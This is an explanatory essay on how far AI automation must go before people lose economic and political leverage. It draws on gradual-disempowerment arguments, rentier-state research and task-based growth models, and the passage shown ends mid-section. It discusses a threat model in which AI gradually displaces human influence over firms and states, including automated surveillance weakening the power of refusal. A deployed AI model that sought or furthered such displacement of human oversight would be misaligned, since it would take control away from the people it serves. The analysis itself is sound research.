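# How much of the economy must AI run before people lose leverage over it?

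## What is being measured, and what human leverage is

People have influence over an economy partly because it cannot run without them. Firms need workers to produce things and customers to buy them, and governments need taxpayers to fund them. Workers can therefore strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and a government that impoverishes its taxpayers soon runs short of revenue. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing range of work that only people could do a few years ago. If human influence rests on the economy's need for people, that influence may fail beyond some level of automation, and it would be useful to know roughly where that level is before reaching it.

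*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they have relied on human participation, and that this reliance could gradually disappear without any AI system seizing power.

Whether people keep leverage over the economy is a different question from whether AI will destroy jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sorts the forecasts about jobs into three camps: the alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect the change to take several decades or more, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it removes. A country might lose half its jobs while its people still steer the economy through votes and shareholdings. People might also have little influence even with nearly everyone employed, if nobody would miss their work when it stopped.

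### Tasks, and what counts as AI doing one

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract or checking an applicant's income. Most studies of AI and work take their tasks from O*NET, an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes around 900 occupations and lists about twenty tasks for each. For example, the entry for loan officers includes meeting applicants, analysing their finances, approving loans within set limits and referring larger ones to management. Researchers ask whether AI could do each task, or whether people already use AI for it. They then add up the answers to get a task share, the fraction of economic tasks that AI does.

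O*NET has ratings for how important and how frequent each task is, but no figures for the hours it takes up across the economy or the value it produces. Calculating a share of hours or value requires other data.

The share of tasks AI can do also depends a good deal on whether a task is a day's assignment or a whole project. Tawil describes two tests with results from the spring of 2026. The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval took professionals seven hours on average, and on a subset of 220 of them, expert judges preferred GPT-5.4's work to a human's, or called it a tie, 83% of the time. Scale AI's Remote Labor Index used freelance projects that would take a person several days, and the best system, built on Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human standard on about 4% of them. Stronger models have come out since, so neither number shows what AI can do now. The two tests also differed in their material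 and grading, but such a large gap between tests of the same generation of models is still a reason to be wary of any single "share of tasks".

There is also a difference between what AI could do and what it does. Task-based studies of what AI could do give an upper bound, as Tawil notes. One much-cited estimate is that GPT-4, with software built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. But AI can speed up a task without doing all of it. A lawyer who gets a draft contract in a minute and spends two hours correcting it has saved an afternoon but has still done a good part of the job. AI performs a task autonomously when it completes the task with little or no human input between the request and the result. Studies of usage records similarly distinguish automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user and AI work on it together.

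### One lender, three shares

The share of the economy that AI runs depends on what one counts. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. AI handles the 900 simple ones from start to finish, and people handle the 100 largest. A simple application is for $10,000 and would take a staff member half an hour, while a large one is for $1 million and takes ten hours. For simplicity, suppose the lender approves every application.

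| What is counted | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Staff hours the work would take | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Money lent | $9 million | $100 million | 8% |

All three figures are correct, so a newspaper could report that AI makes nine in ten of this lender's decisions, and the lender could reply that people control 92% of its lending.

Which figure matters depends on the concern. The count of applications is the natural measure of the public's experience of the lender, since 900 out of 1,000 customers get their answer from a machine. The hours are relevant to wages, since AI has replaced a little under a third of the payroll if all staff earn the same. The money is the best guide to what the remaining staff could hold up by walking out.

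AI uses no staff hours, so its share in the hours figure has to be estimated from how long people would have taken to do the same work. That estimate becomes less reliable the longer people go without doing the work themselves.

AI's share can also rise without anyone losing work. Suppose AI makes small loans so cheap to process that the lender takes on 9,000 of them instead of 900. AI's share rises to 99% of applications, 82% of hours and 47% of the money, but the same people still settle the same 100 large loans.

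### Doing the work and having the say

So far the example has not distinguished doing the work from deciding, which the lender could separate. AI might perform a task, such as assembling an applicant's file, recommend a decision, such as a refusal, or hold decision authority, which is the power to settle what is done. In the example AI has authority over the 900 simple loans, but a manager chose the cut-off between simple and large loans, and can lower it tomorrow or switch the system off. None of the three shares measures that manager's power.

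They would also miss a shift in the other direction. If AI wrote a recommendation on each of the 100 large loans and busy loan officers accepted every one, people would still settle 92% of the lending on paper, but in practice they might be settling very little of it. Conversely, a law requiring a human signature on all 1,000 loans would cut AI's share of formal decisions to zero, even if the people signing never opened a file. A task share measures, at best, who does the work, and finding out who could have decided otherwise requires separate evidence.

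### Where leverage comes from

Human leverage is people's ability to change what firms and states do by withholding or redirecting work, spending, taxes, capital or votes. Workers can strike, or refuse to join an industry they think harmful. Shoppers can boycott a company or buy from its rival. Taxpayers can resist a tax or move away, so a government that needs their money has to bargain with them over what they get for it. Shareholders can replace a board or sell their stake. Voters can remove a government and elect one that will change the laws that bind everyone.

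Most of this leverage works without anyone deliberately using it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit acts, such as votes and boycotts, from the implicit influence people have because institutions depend on them, and they think the implicit kind matters more. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy even if no one threatens a tax revolt. The distinction seems right, but it makes leverage harder to measure. Strikes can be counted, but there is no record of the harmful policies a government never tried because it needed its workforce.

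The economic channels also depend on one another. For most households, wages fund spending, savings and much of the tax they pay, so a collapse in demand for human work would soon weaken the others. Voting does not depend on wages in the same way.

Leverage also depends on the other side's alternatives. A strike is stronger when the employer finds it harder to manage without the strikers, so unions can lose leverage just because a capable AI system is available, even before it takes over any of their members' tasks. Measures of AI use may therefore understate this loss.

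### The starting point in the United States

The usual measure for work is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

That number covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. Self-employed people have no wage for statisticians to observe, so the bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of around 60%, roughly stable for over a century, but they take it from a different series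 that covers GDP as a whole, so the seven-point gap between the two figures does not mean that labour's share has fallen.

Small movements deserve little weight because the figures can be revised. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second quarter at 52.8%. It presumably revised that figure upward later, since otherwise 53.0% could not be the record low.

More importantly, the labour share can fall even if no machine replaces anyone. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the first published figures for the second quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% while the price of nonfarm business output rose at 7.0%, so the share fell even though hours worked rose slightly, by 0.3%. The record low therefore does show how income is divided, but it is weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

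For spending, the corresponding figure is consumption as a share of GDP. It was 67.8% in the first quarter of 2024, according to *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. PBS's *Consumer spending pushes U.S. economy up 4.4% in third quarter* (2026) gives a rounder figure of 70%. Consumer spending ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Households could not withhold all of that, because it includes medical care that insurers and public programmes pay for and the notional rent that statisticians assign to people who own their homes. Even so, most of the demand in the economy is for what firms sell to consumers, which gives consumers a good deal of leverage.

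### A threshold or a slide

Both figures could decline steadily for decades. In that case, each additional point of automation would reduce people's leverage by about as much as the one before, and a later government could regain it with about as much effort as an earlier one. A disempowerment threshold is a level of AI involvement beyond which leverage falls sharply or cannot be recovered.

The lender shows how a smooth change in the share could produce a sharp change in leverage. Suppose it must keep a third of its lending going to pay its own creditors. At the start, a walkout by the loan officers stops 92% of the lending, so the firm has to come to terms or fail. As AI takes over the large loans one at a time, each transfer slightly weakens the threat of a strike. After the 28th, AI alone can keep just over a third of the lending going, so a strike would reduce the lender's profit but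 could not make it fail. By then, AI's share of hours has risen from 31% to 50%, but its share of applications has risen only from 90% to 92.8%, a change most observers would ignore. The lender's debts determine where this threshold falls, and none of the shares include them.

Irreversibility is a separate matter and can develop slowly. If the lender expects AI to take over the large loans eventually, it has little reason to train new loan officers, and after some years there may be nobody left who could take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals in general to cut their investment in human skills in anticipation of automation.

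There is no agreed figure for such a threshold for the economy as a whole. None of the six claims on which Kulveit and colleagues build their argument contains a percentage. People who think about the problem also disagree about which quantity a threshold would apply to.

There are four views on how much automation it would take for people to lose leverage over the economy. The first is that leverage fades well before full automation, as institutions come to rely less on people's work, spending and taxes. A more optimistic view is that leverage lasts until AI can do the last bottleneck tasks, which are those that limit growth however much the rest of the economy produces. A third view is that ownership and law matter more than who does the work, so people could keep control of a highly automated economy or lose control of a lightly automated one. The fourth is that the danger lies in dependence,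 so people could lose leverage even if only a small share of decisions were automated, provided nobody could do without those decisions or overrule them any longer.

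## The view that leverage fades well before full automation

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest case that people would lose leverage early. In their account of the state, public education and political rights spread in large part because governments needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They argue that even the autocrats of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government might still fund schools because voters demanded it, but no longer because it needed skilled workers and the taxes they pay.

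On this view, influence that rests on being useful could fade well before AI does everything. A finance ministry, for example, can compare what another billion dollars would earn in schools with what it would earn in power stations for data centres. The power stations could earn more while most people still had jobs. Kulveit and colleagues do not spell out this budget decision, but it illustrates their argument.

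They also expect deliberate control to weaken. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from such refusals or from mass protests.

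On this view, earlier machines did not weaken people's leverage because they took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

### Why firms would hand over the work

This can happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues describe four ordinary pressures on firms, the most familiar being competition. Suppose the lender from the earlier example has its officers review every large loan, which takes days, while a rival lets AI decide in minutes. If the rival's loans go bad no more often, the lender will lose customers until it does the same or finds borrowers who will pay for human review. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on decisions about investment and suppliers, so that firms would give up authority as well as tasks. This depends on AI's judgement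 being good, because a rival whose AI approves too many bad loans will soon go bankrupt, and other lenders will see the danger of copying it.

AI is also easier to scale. Training one loan officer takes years, whereas a firm with a capable AI system can run as many copies as its computing power allows. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms that can grow without hiring, even when other firms' staff do excellent work.

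Regulation adds to AI's advantage over human workers. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while software carries few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues go too far in calling this a regulatory vacuum, since laws on lending and discrimination bind a firm whether a person or a machine makes its decisions. The tax gap is harder to dispute, because if a worker and an AI system do equally good work at the same pre-tax price, payroll tax alone makes the AI system cheaper.

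Anticipatory disinvestment is the cut in training that firms and individuals make because they expect automation. It matters most for setting a threshold based on AI's share of the economy, because it can start before AI does any of the work. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years may decide against becoming a radiologist, and a hospital with the same expectation may close its training places. The resulting shortage could develop before AI reads any scans, and it gives the hospital a reason to buy the AI system even if the original forecast was poor.

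However, while the hospital still needs radiologists, a shortage gives the ones it has more leverage, and they can ask for more. They lose that advantage once the AI works.

### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but steer a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of its income that people receive and spend falls from 100% to 20%. People then have twice their original income, but the other 80% of spending comes largely from AI operations buying computing equipment and energy. Firms that once had to please households now earn most of their money from other customers. People could not detect this change from their living standards, which would be rising.

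Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured output is high. In the simplest case, AI operations could earn more from land, energy and raw materials than households can pay for them, making food and housing expensive even as entertainment becomes nearly free. Firms might also stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people. This outcome is much more speculative than relative disempowerment, since governments would have to let it continue for years even though the people affected would certainly notice.

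One reply to both scenarios is that people own the companies that own the AI, so they can still direct the income. Another is that governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the second that the payments would prevent poverty but make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. People living on a state income could not put pressure on the state by threatening to withhold taxes, as taxpayers can.

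To measure all this, the paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. For politics, it suggests tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. AI's share of GDP would be awkward to calculate because national accounts record an AI system's earnings as its owner's profit. Unsupervised spending looks more promising because it comes closer to measuring decision authority than any task share does.

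Kulveit and colleagues never give a level at which any of these measures becomes worrying. The percentages in their paper describe today's economy or, in a quotation from the researcher Andrew Critch, the probability of human extinction. They leave the question of where "key thresholds or tipping points" lie to future research.

### Junior staff first

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that entry-level workers would lose out first. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. They think most firms would not dismiss anyone at first but would hire fewer graduates. As the systems improved, firms would stop entry-level hiring, and a recession or a bad quarter would then prompt them to lay off their remaining juniors. Middle managers would follow, until only the top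 executives remained to direct the AI.

Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. They also suggest that a few boards might eventually replace executives with AI, though they call this their most speculative step. Their account applies to large white-collar firms, and they accept that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical managers could slow the process. They expect senior jobs that depend on prestige or personal relationships to last longer.

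If AI replaces junior staff first and executives last, the early losses of leverage would be easy to miss. A union can strike over layoffs, but graduates whom a firm never hired have no work to withhold from it. The firm would also lose its supply of future managers, because senior staff mostly start as junior staff. Towards the end, human executives would still make every important decision, so a survey of who makes decisions would show people in charge, even though ordinary employees had no leverage because there were hardly any left. Employment data are more useful than this thought experiment for judging whether AI has already cut junior hiring.

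### The comparison with oil states

The essay's title plays on the "resource curse", which is that countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to grow slowly and suffer civil wars. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, added that these countries also tend to be less democratic. A government funded by oil has little need for its people's work, and a government funded by AI profits might need it just as little. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison. They admit that nobody has seen a modern society that does not rely on people, so the comparison with oil states, which come closest, is valuable to their argument.

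Political scientists call these countries rentier states. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, defines them as living on income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to generate, and goes mostly to the government. The definition comes from the economist Hazem Beblawi. His version, as Ross quotes it, requires that only a few people produce the income while the majority only distribute or use it, but it gives no percentage.

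Writers on the subject often draw the line where more than 40% of a state's revenue comes from oil or other foreign sources, a threshold they usually credit to the political economist Giacomo Luciani. The threshold is useful for sorting countries into groups, but it is not an estimate of the point at which governments stop listening to their citizens.

Ross objected to cut-offs in general because they imply that oil has little or no influence on how a country is governed until reliance on it passes a threshold. One earlier study had left out countries where fuel made up more than half of exports, and another had set apart those where oil made up at least two-thirds. Ross instead measured oil reliance on a continuous scale, as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP.

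The proposed mechanisms also work by degrees. A government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax may demand less say over government spending. It can also buy support. One case study Ross cites found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants they had once relied on. Another found that Jordan's rulers came under more pressure for representation after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, which suggests that citizens can regain leverage when outside income falls. Oil money can also pay for a larger security force, which Ross treats as a separate explanation.

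The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted the part about taxes. He saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

To test the claim beyond the Middle East, Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states which relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, after allowing for other influences such as income and Islam. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm exports, which need far more workers and whose revenue goes mostly to private producers. The result for farm exports fits the leverage argument well, since it suggests that authoritarianism depends on how many people a government needs to get its money.

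But a comparison between countries can mislead if something else explains both the oil reliance and the dictatorship. A badly run country, for instance, may fail to develop other industries and so look dependent on oil because of its politics. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to address this by using much longer historical records to follow each country over time. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources.

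Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the long records hide a break in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil. Then the governments of producing countries took over the industry and began to keep that income, and Andersen and Ross argue that oil has hindered democracy since. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, later applied several time-series methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on standard measures of democracy and civil liberties.

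Taxation may also no longer lead to representation. In early modern England and France, rulers who needed money had to bargain with the people who had it. Kato and Tanaka (2019), in *Does taxation lose its role in contemporary democratisation?*, start from the observation that taxation appears to have lost this role in the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s. They note that recent autocracies, unlike the early democracies, have tended to adopt ready-made modern tax systems before becoming democratic. They treat the loss as an open question. If it is real, many of today's democracies may not have arisen from the state's dependence on taxpayers, and ending that dependence may do less damage than the early modern cases suggest.

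Norway is the standard counterexample. In Ross's figures, its fuel exports came to 13.46% of GDP in 1995, slightly more than Iran's 11.95% in 1983, yet Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. It still taxes its residents heavily and saves much of its oil income in a public fund, so the government has continued to depend on taxpayers. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive with a large oil income, but not that it could survive if that income replaced taxes.

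Kuwait is a harder test because over 90% of state income came from petroleum, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), a foreign policy institute. Carnegie still described lively parliamentary elections, which a simple rentier theory would not predict. Kuwaitis kept a real say in politics for decades without paying for the state, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. One episode cannot show that oil was the reason, since rulers who need taxes also close parliaments.

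This evidence gives some support to the view that leverage fades early, but less than its advocates need. Independence from taxpayers may well help a ruling group stay in power. There is much less reason to think it would make an established democracy undemocratic, and most of the countries now adopting AI fastest are established democracies.

### Where the 40% line would fall

Suppose a government did become less responsive once 40% of its revenue no longer came from taxes on wages. How far would the labour share have to fall? Take a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion and a labour share of 60%, so that workers earn $600 billion. A 35% tax on wages raises $210 billion and all other taxes raise $90 billion, so wage taxes provide 70% of the government's $300 billion revenue.

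If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital while GDP, total revenue and the wage-tax rate stay the same, wage-tax revenue falls in proportion to the labour share, and the government makes up the difference from other taxes. If *L* is the new labour share in per cent, wage taxes supply 70 × *L*/60 per cent of revenue. Wage taxes fall to 60% of revenue, and other sources reach 40%, when *L* = 60 × 60/70, or about 51.4%.

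| Labour share | Wage taxes as a share of revenue | Other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 51.4% | 60% | 40% |
| 42.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 65% |

A fall of less than nine points would therefore be enough. The tax change would also be small. If all the other revenue came from taxes on the owners' income, their average rate would only have to rise from 22.5% to 24.7%, because there would be more of that income to tax.

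The 51.4% is not directly comparable with the record-low US labour share of 53.0%, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the US is close to that point. The US figure covers only nonfarm businesses, while the 60% in the example is a share of the whole economy. The example's tax mix is also invented.

If the economy grows, the same labour share can leave a government more or less reliant on wage taxes. Suppose GDP rises by half, to $1,500 billion, while workers still earn $600 billion. The labour share drops to 40% without anyone taking a pay cut. If the government grows in step with the economy, wage taxes now supply only 47% of its revenue, well past the line. If it keeps spending $300 billion, they still supply 70%. A tax revolt would cost it $210 billion in either case, as before, but a larger government could borrow or cut back more easily to cover the loss.

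### Why a line for oil may not fit AI

The example treats all revenue other than wage tax like oil money, but most of it is not. Sales taxes depend on households having money to spend, and taxes on small businesses depend on their owners' work. A country that already raises half its revenue from sales and company taxes would be over the 40% line without any AI. A fairer test would count only revenue that doesn't depend on what residents do, which for most governments would be a much smaller amount.

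AI companies also need customers. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, so their own citizens can be poor without hurting sales. An AI company that sells to banks, shops and hospitals at home depends indirectly on the people who use them. This dependence would weaken if AI operations came to buy mainly from one another, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, but consumers still account for about two-thirds of US spending.

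Another difference is that AI profits go to companies first, while oil income in most rentier states goes straight to the government. Andersen and Ross think oil income's effect on democracy became visible only after governments had taken that income from the oil companies. A government that wanted to live on AI profits would have to tax firms that can lobby, move their profits abroad or threaten to leave. Citizens might still lose leverage over the state, but some of it would pass to those firms and their owners, so the government would not be free to do as it liked. A government that took over its AI companies would be much more like an oil state.

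The oil comparison may be too reassuring in one respect. Oil money can pay soldiers, police and officials, but it cannot do their jobs, so the ruler of an oil state still needs many people to obey. An AI system might do some of those jobs. The history of oil states therefore doesn't show what happens when a government can do without both its taxpayers and much of its police force.

For ordinary work, though, an economy with a labour share of 51% is very different from an oil state. A few workers produce most of an oil state's income, and the oil would keep flowing if everyone else stayed at home. In the example, people still earn about half of all income because firms still need their work, and a general strike would stop most of the economy unless AI could take over the strikers' jobs.

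## The view that leverage lasts until the last indispensable tasks are automated

On the second view, the threat of a general strike remains effective as long as production needs something only people can do, even if that is a small fraction of all tasks. Economists have developed this idea in some detail because the need for human work also determines what people would earn. Their models divide production into tasks, allow either people or machines to do each one, and calculate who gets the income.

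### When the labour share follows the task share

The simplest of these models comes from the economist Joseph Zeira. As Aghion, Jones and Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, people start out doing every task, and automating a task means that a unit of capital does it instead of a unit of labour. Total output is the product of the quantities of all the tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, which economists call Cobb-Douglas production. Its main property is that each task's share of total spending stays constant, because firms buy twice as much of a task when its price halves.

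Workers' share of income then equals the share of tasks that have not been automated. If there are ten equally important tasks and machines do six of them, workers get 40% of income and the owners of the machines get 60%. Each further percentage point of automation lowers workers' share by one point, so their share falls steadily, with no threshold.

This doesn't fit the historical record. Aghion and colleagues point out that machines have been taking over tasks since the industrial revolution, yet the labour share stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

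### When tasks are poor substitutes

The usual solution is to assume that extra output from one task does little to make up for a shortage in another. A restaurant with a very fast dishwasher can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can make. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. It is 1 in Cobb-Douglas production and 0 when tasks must be used in fixed proportions, like engines and wheels in a car. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that when *s* is not 1, the labour share also depends on wages and the cost of capital.

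Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a model of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. Let *b* be the automated fraction of tasks, *K* the amount of work machines can do, and *L* the amount people can do, measured in the same units. The labour share is A/(A + B), where:

A = (1 − b)^(1/s) × L^((s − 1)/s)

B = b^(1/s) × K^((s − 1)/s)

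A is proportional to what workers earn and B to what the owners of the machines earn. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and machines can do 1,000 times as much work as people. A/B then simplifies to 1,000 × ((1 − b)/b)². With 90% of tasks automated, A/B is 12.35, so workers get $12.35 for every $1 the owners get, or about 93% of income.

| Automated tasks | Labour share if *s* = 1 | Labour share if *s* = 0.5 | Wage if *s* = 0.5, as a multiple of the wage before automation |
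|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 93% | 86 |
| 97% | 3% | 49% | 266 |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 86 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Workers do extremely well until machines have taken about 97% of tasks, and then lose everything they gained over the next three points.

The fall comes late because human work stays scarce until almost all tasks are automated. With 90% of tasks automated, each automated task gets about 111 times as much work as each human one. Output needs both kinds of task, so firms would pay a great deal for more human work and hardly anything for more machine work. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the tasks people had left. The same number of workers crowd into the remaining tasks, so each automated task now gets only about 10 times as much work as each human one. At 99.9%, both kinds of task get the same amount of work, and an hour of human work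 earns only what the equivalent machine time earns.

Korinek and Suh show that this last point is a true threshold, which the economy reaches when *b*/(1 − *b*) equals *K*/*L*. Beyond it, the formula above no longer applies, because some people go back to doing automated tasks alongside the machines. Their wages stay at the machine rate even though machines still can't do some tasks. So the second view is slightly too optimistic about income, because workers stop being scarce shortly before the last task is automated.

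### What moves the fall

The 97% in this example depends on the values chosen for *s* and *K*/*L*. The labour share reaches 50% when A equals B, which happens when *b*/(1 − *b*) = (*K*/*L*)^(1 − *s*). The value of *b* that satisfies this equation differs widely between economies.

| Machine work for each unit of human work | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 76% | 61% |
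| 1,000 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 91% |

The harder it is to replace one task with another, the later the fall comes. Having more machines also delays it, because machines that can't do the remaining tasks make the people who can do them scarcer. Automating more tasks without adding many machines hurts workers.

The fall is also steep. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten times as much machine work as human work and *s* at 0.2, the wage bill rises until machines do about 80% of tasks. It starts to fall when they do around 83%, and drops by about 85% in total. No survey of AI use is accurate enough to distinguish 80% from 83%, so a government tracking the share of tasks done by machines would probably get no useful warning.

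### What the last 70 years suggest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much of the US economy machines had already automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. The labour shares below are 100% minus capital's share of income in the private business sector, so they are not directly comparable with the 53.0% for nonfarm businesses.

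| Year | Automated tasks | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 58% |

Automation rose by 48 points while the labour share fell by 7. Under Cobb-Douglas production with equally weighted tasks, labour would have received only 19% of income in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti set *s* at 0.3, partly because nearly all published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1. They also cite computers as evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that firms spent a smaller part of their income on far more of it. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive tasks at a third of GDP and calculate, by the same logic, that infinitely productive machines for all of them would raise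 GDP by less than a fifth.

The task estimates are the weak part. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and mark the draft as preliminary. In their main estimate, machines have improved at automated tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. But the broad pattern is hard to dismiss, since few people would argue that machines took over only a few per cent of tasks between 1950 and 2023.

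Korinek and Suh's simpler formula reproduces the 2023 figures, with *s* at 0.3, if machines do about nine times as much work as people, far short of 1,000 times. If AI then raised the automated share from 81% to 90% without adding any machine capacity, the labour share would fall from 58% to about 10%. This is a rough calculation, because Jones and Tonetti let the productivity of machines differ from task to task, and in practice AI would arrive with a lot of new computing equipment. Still, it shows that the fall could be close unless machine capacity grows fast enough as automation spreads.

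Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities. If 3% of tasks stay human for ever, machine work becomes so abundant that the labour share rises towards 100%. If machines can do every task by some date, the labour share falls to zero. If the human fraction keeps shrinking but never quite vanishes, the labour share stays at a little over 60%. So the eventual division of income depends almost entirely on the last few per cent of tasks, about which there is very little evidence.

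Economic growth wouldn't answer the question soon either. In the version that continues the trends of private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even Charles Jones's fastest scenario is too slow. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in that scenario, but the blogger expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30%.

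### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks, so the fact that new technology has usually created new jobs doesn't show that there will always be something for people to do. The tasks they have in mind are much smaller than those in O*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. Similarly, a prompt engineer decides what output is wanted, writes a request, reads the answer and considers whether to try again, and people did all of those things long before AI.

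Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation they require and assume that automation moves up the ranking. If there is no limit to how demanding human tasks can be, some will always be out of reach. If the finite capacity of the human brain sets a limit, AI will reach the last task on a definite date. They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise nearly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
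| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large fraction quickly, the rest slowly and without end | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Kulveit and colleagues' chart of wages uses the baseline AGI scenario. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because the economy builds enough machines to make human work scarce again. It is less clear whether leverage would recover too. The model doesn't include a government, which in nine years could rewrite labour law or get used to ignoring people whose work it doesn't need.

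Even if humans always have some tasks left, wages can collapse when automation outpaces investment in machines. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, this eventually happens if AI takes over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Below 9%, wages keep up with output and the labour share settles at a steady level. Between 9% and 18%, wages rise forever but more slowly than output, so the labour share tends to zero. (The paper gives this limit as one, which contradicts its own growth rates.) These thresholds are for the speed of automation, which can't be inferred from the share of tasks automated at a single point in time.

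Workers fare worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. The fixed supply holds back investment in machines, so automation eventually outpaces investment and labour stops being scarce, even if there are always some tasks that only humans can do. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, where the fixed resource gets 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

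A society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after AI became able to do everything. In their simulation, a government that wants the fastest possible wage growth leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it down. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost all the output it could have had.

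Faster wage growth would not preserve workers' position in the economy. Wages do best in this model at the 9% threshold, where the long-run labour share is zero, so a government would have to choose between making workers as rich as possible and keeping the economy dependent on them. Jobs reserved for people might also be hard to defend. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, for example, people might no longer want human judges.

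### Work that people keep but nobody needs

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power keeps growing without limit, and asks what happens to the work people still do. He divides that work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending countries, and supplementary work, which people value but which need not expand for the economy to grow. Supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality and judging.

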